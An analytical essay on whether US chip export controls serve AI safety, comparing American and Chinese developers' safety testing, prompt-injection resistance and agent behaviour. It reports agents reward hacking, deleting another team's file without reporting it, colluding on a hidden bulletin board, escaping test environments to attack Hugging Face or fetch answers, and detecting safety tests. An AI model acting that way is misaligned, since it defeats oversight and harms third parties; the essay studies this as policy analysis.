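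Less careful states need few chips to train or run an agentic model if they start from existing ones. Two hundred H100s could repeat all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning (RL) for R1 in a month, and the base models are free to download. Kimi K3 can run on a small group of chips, since its parameters, at half a byte each, fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 H100s. British testers judged that K3 can attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone gives it a way into the network, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

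For Russia, Iran and North Korea, the most important factor is how careful the developers who publish open-weight models are. Most of the strongest of these developers are Chinese.

### Safety frameworks and testing before release

Many developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR counted twelve companies with one by the end of 2025. They included the leading American laboratories and G42, but no Chinese company, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one.

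Testing follows a similar pattern, with large differences inside the United States. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against reckless AI development, found in July 2025 that only three of the seven companies it studied, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported serious tests for dangers such as biological terrorism. The institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what five American and three Chinese developers tested. Even Anthropic's programme, which includes long virology tasks that the company designed with outside specialists, has no tests for chemical weapons.

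In December 2025 the institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek all got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The expert panel that graded them relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests its models privately and publishes nothing does badly. That probably hurts Chinese companies more. Still, the American companies xAI and Meta got the same grade as DeepSeek despite having far more chips.

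Chinese researchers study loss of control. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models would copy themselves to other machines when placed in escape scenarios. It also looked at agents that add to their own memory and tools as they work, which can slowly change their behaviour in unintended ways. But this laboratory does not build China's strongest agents, and the companies that do have published much less. CAISI noted that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability.

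Hijacking means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were about twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's later tests. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar entries and documents), CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them worked. An automated attacker that kept improving its messages succeeded, but GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

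GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a known trick for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals out of it.

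The LessWrong post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* tracks risk indices for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control over time. The indices stayed low for the GPT and Claude families. They rose sharply in some areas for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, and later fell. Chinese developers seem to be improving on safety from a lower starting point.

### How often agents cheat

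More direct evidence comes from watching agents at work. The American security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the job. Its researchers give each model 25 ordinary tasks and repeat each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table combines reward hacking rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

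| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| SpaceX Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Chinese results are for open-weight models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia did badly. If the two Chinese developers' models fall within the open-weight range, they cheated at least 20 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but less often than two closed American models.

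These rates are imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the true rate could be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on new ones. UK AISI measures cheating differently, with an AI monitor that reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as minimums because the monitor misses some cases.

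Gray Swan's hijacking tests show a clearer gap between open and closed models than between Chinese and American ones. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that attackers using 15 different attacks took over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 per cent of the time, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, and the two best Gemini 4 models about 2.5 per cent of the time.

The security firm Irregular found in tests that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 also broke its instructions, cheating to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

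Good results on safety tests may also be unreliable, because models can often detect the tests. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models in invented situations that threatened their goals or their continued operation. On the laboratory's measure of recognizing the test and adjusting to it, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent and GLM-5.1 scored 39 per cent (The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Anthropic has reported the same problem in its own models, so comparisons between Chinese and American models may partly reflect which models behave best when they detect a test.

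### Escapes from test environments

The most serious loss of control on record happened at an American company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in a closed environment. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Some broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might have held the answers. They used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into part of its live systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangers, called it "the first true AI safety incident". Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because the safeguards on leading American models interfered with the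 work.

Agents from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from tests and hacked real companies that summer. Kimi K3 escaped too, but it did not attack anyone. Its testers had left an internet connection open by mistake, and K3 used it to take the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) cautions that this may not make K3 safer, since it didn't need to hack to get answers that were freely available. The Next Web (2026) adds that the American models were unreleased or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, while anyone can download K3.

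American laboratories have had the worst known accidents partly because they have the strongest agents, and perhaps also because they disclose more. By keeping the most computing power in the United States, chip controls help keep the most dangerous agents there, where an accident is most likely to be serious. This is a weakness in the safety argument for the controls.

### Careful companies and careful governments

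A government and the companies under it can behave very differently. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data and RL tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). No law is known to have required this, and it did nothing to improve Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips, which BIS restricts based on where the company is headquartered.

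China's binding rules on AI grew out of its control of information. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, which largely concerns the models' output, including on politics. Warnings that AI could escape human control appear in non-binding documents, such as the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025.

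In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on dangerous AI. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that write or modify malware, and would restrict exports of tools that find software flaws. It cites the threat to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Like the American rules, the draft limits who can get the technology, and it would not stop anyone in China from building or using such tools.

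Governments can also misuse agents that careful companies built. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers did not need to train a model or buy a chip. The American government's own purposes are also partly military, and the export rules do not limit how it uses agents.

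Published evidence therefore supports part of the premise. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more, test more and now produce better-behaved agents than the leading Chinese developers. But American companies differ from each other as much as the two countries do. Chip controls benefit Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division, which owns Colossus 2, equally, yet the division's Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs.

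### Does anyone use the lead?

The safety argument's final premise is that someone will use the delay. A laboratory that is months ahead has time to hold back a bad model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

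The pause delayed OpenAI by about a month, much less than most estimates of China's lag. It shows that a leading company can put safety ahead of a release date. It is weaker evidence that the lead over China made this possible, because OpenAI's closest competitors are American. Google released its Gemini 4 models the same autumn, and Anthropic's best models were about as strong. Chip controls do not reduce competition among these companies, and may increase it if they give them more chips.

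A lead can also give defenders time. If American models find software flaws six months before Chinese ones do, companies can fix many of them first. Seth reported that the White House started an initiative in July 2026 to coordinate with AI companies on handling such flaws. A month earlier, however, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. The leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was months away from making cyberattacks much more dangerous.

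Many people inside the laboratories doubt that the time is being used well. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies have reportedly struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

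Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models from criminals, but Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Agents that do AI research inside a company have access to its computers and code, and outsiders cannot test them. If the companies keep training stronger models anyway, the lead over China will be in models they cannot yet control.

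### The argument about racing

Critics go further and argue that the controls make both sides less careful. A simple model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, helps show what this disagreement depends on.

Two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by the other team at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity, also between 0 and 1.

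Suppose both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, the value to the follower of letting the leader win. Rearranged, the follower overtakes whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is greater than e.

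The leader is safer when its lead is larger and enmity is lower. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.4, safety rises to 0.67. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. Controls therefore improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

The model leaves out many things, most importantly competition between American laboratories. When two of them are only a few weeks apart, Δ is close to zero, so even mild enmity reduces safety, and a longer lead over China cannot prevent this. The model also assumes that each side understands the danger. A team that thinks disaster is unlikely will take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

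Nobody has measured how much hostility the controls add, but China has made its opposition clear. In October 2023, a day after BIS released its stricter chip rule, China published a *Global AI Governance Initiative* that opposed exclusive blocs and "technological monopolies" that disrupt the supply chain. The same document called for AI to stay under human control. Chinese officials thus present the controls as an obstacle to the cooperation that safety needs, a position that also serves their interest in getting the chips. In 2025, China limited rare earth exports, partly in response to American export controls, which shows that the hostility can have practical effects.

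The controls have not ended talks on AI between the United States and China, and agreement is still possible. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rule, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was modest, neither side could verify it, and it did not restrict any laboratory. Officials from the two countries were still discussing AI in July 2026, when they met in Chengdu. Nobody knows what the two governments might have agreed without the controls.

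Chinese progress also affects the American debate. Axios noted that GLM-5.2's release raised new questions about how fast China was catching up, while officials were trying to prepare for more dangerous models. In July, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic argued for tighter controls to extend the American lead. Each strong Chinese model gives some Americans a reason to restrict chips further and others a reason to train faster, but faster training uses up the time that the controls are meant to gain.

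### Trading chips for safety commitments

Some researchers would use access to chips as an incentive. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed an alliance modelled on how states with nuclear technology have shared its peaceful uses. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. States that accepted the safety rules could get chips, so access would depend more on a state's conduct than on whether it was on an embargo list.

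Such a deal needs a way to check what members train. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a method in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model's parameters during training, and the developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors compare fingerprints from a sample of chips with the record, then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the recorded data and method lead from one fingerprint to the next. They could detect a large undeclared run without watching every chip. The method would show how a developer trained a model, but inspectors would still have to test how the finished agent behaves.

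American law already provides some of the means to tie chip access to safety practices. The Diffusion Rule offered larger allowances in return for security assurances, and BIS now decides case by case on H200 sales to China and on large rentals to Chinese companies. It could make those licences depend on testing models before release, reporting accidents, or keeping the most dangerous models' parameters private.

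Washington would have to offer something Beijing wants. China has limited its companies' purchases of H200s, so offering more of them might achieve little. Beijing would probably value high-bandwidth memory more, since it asked for relief from the controls on that memory in 2025, but supplying it would also help Huawei make its own chips, which American licences don't cover. Chinese officials would presumably want inspections of American laboratories in return, and Washington has shown no sign of offering them.
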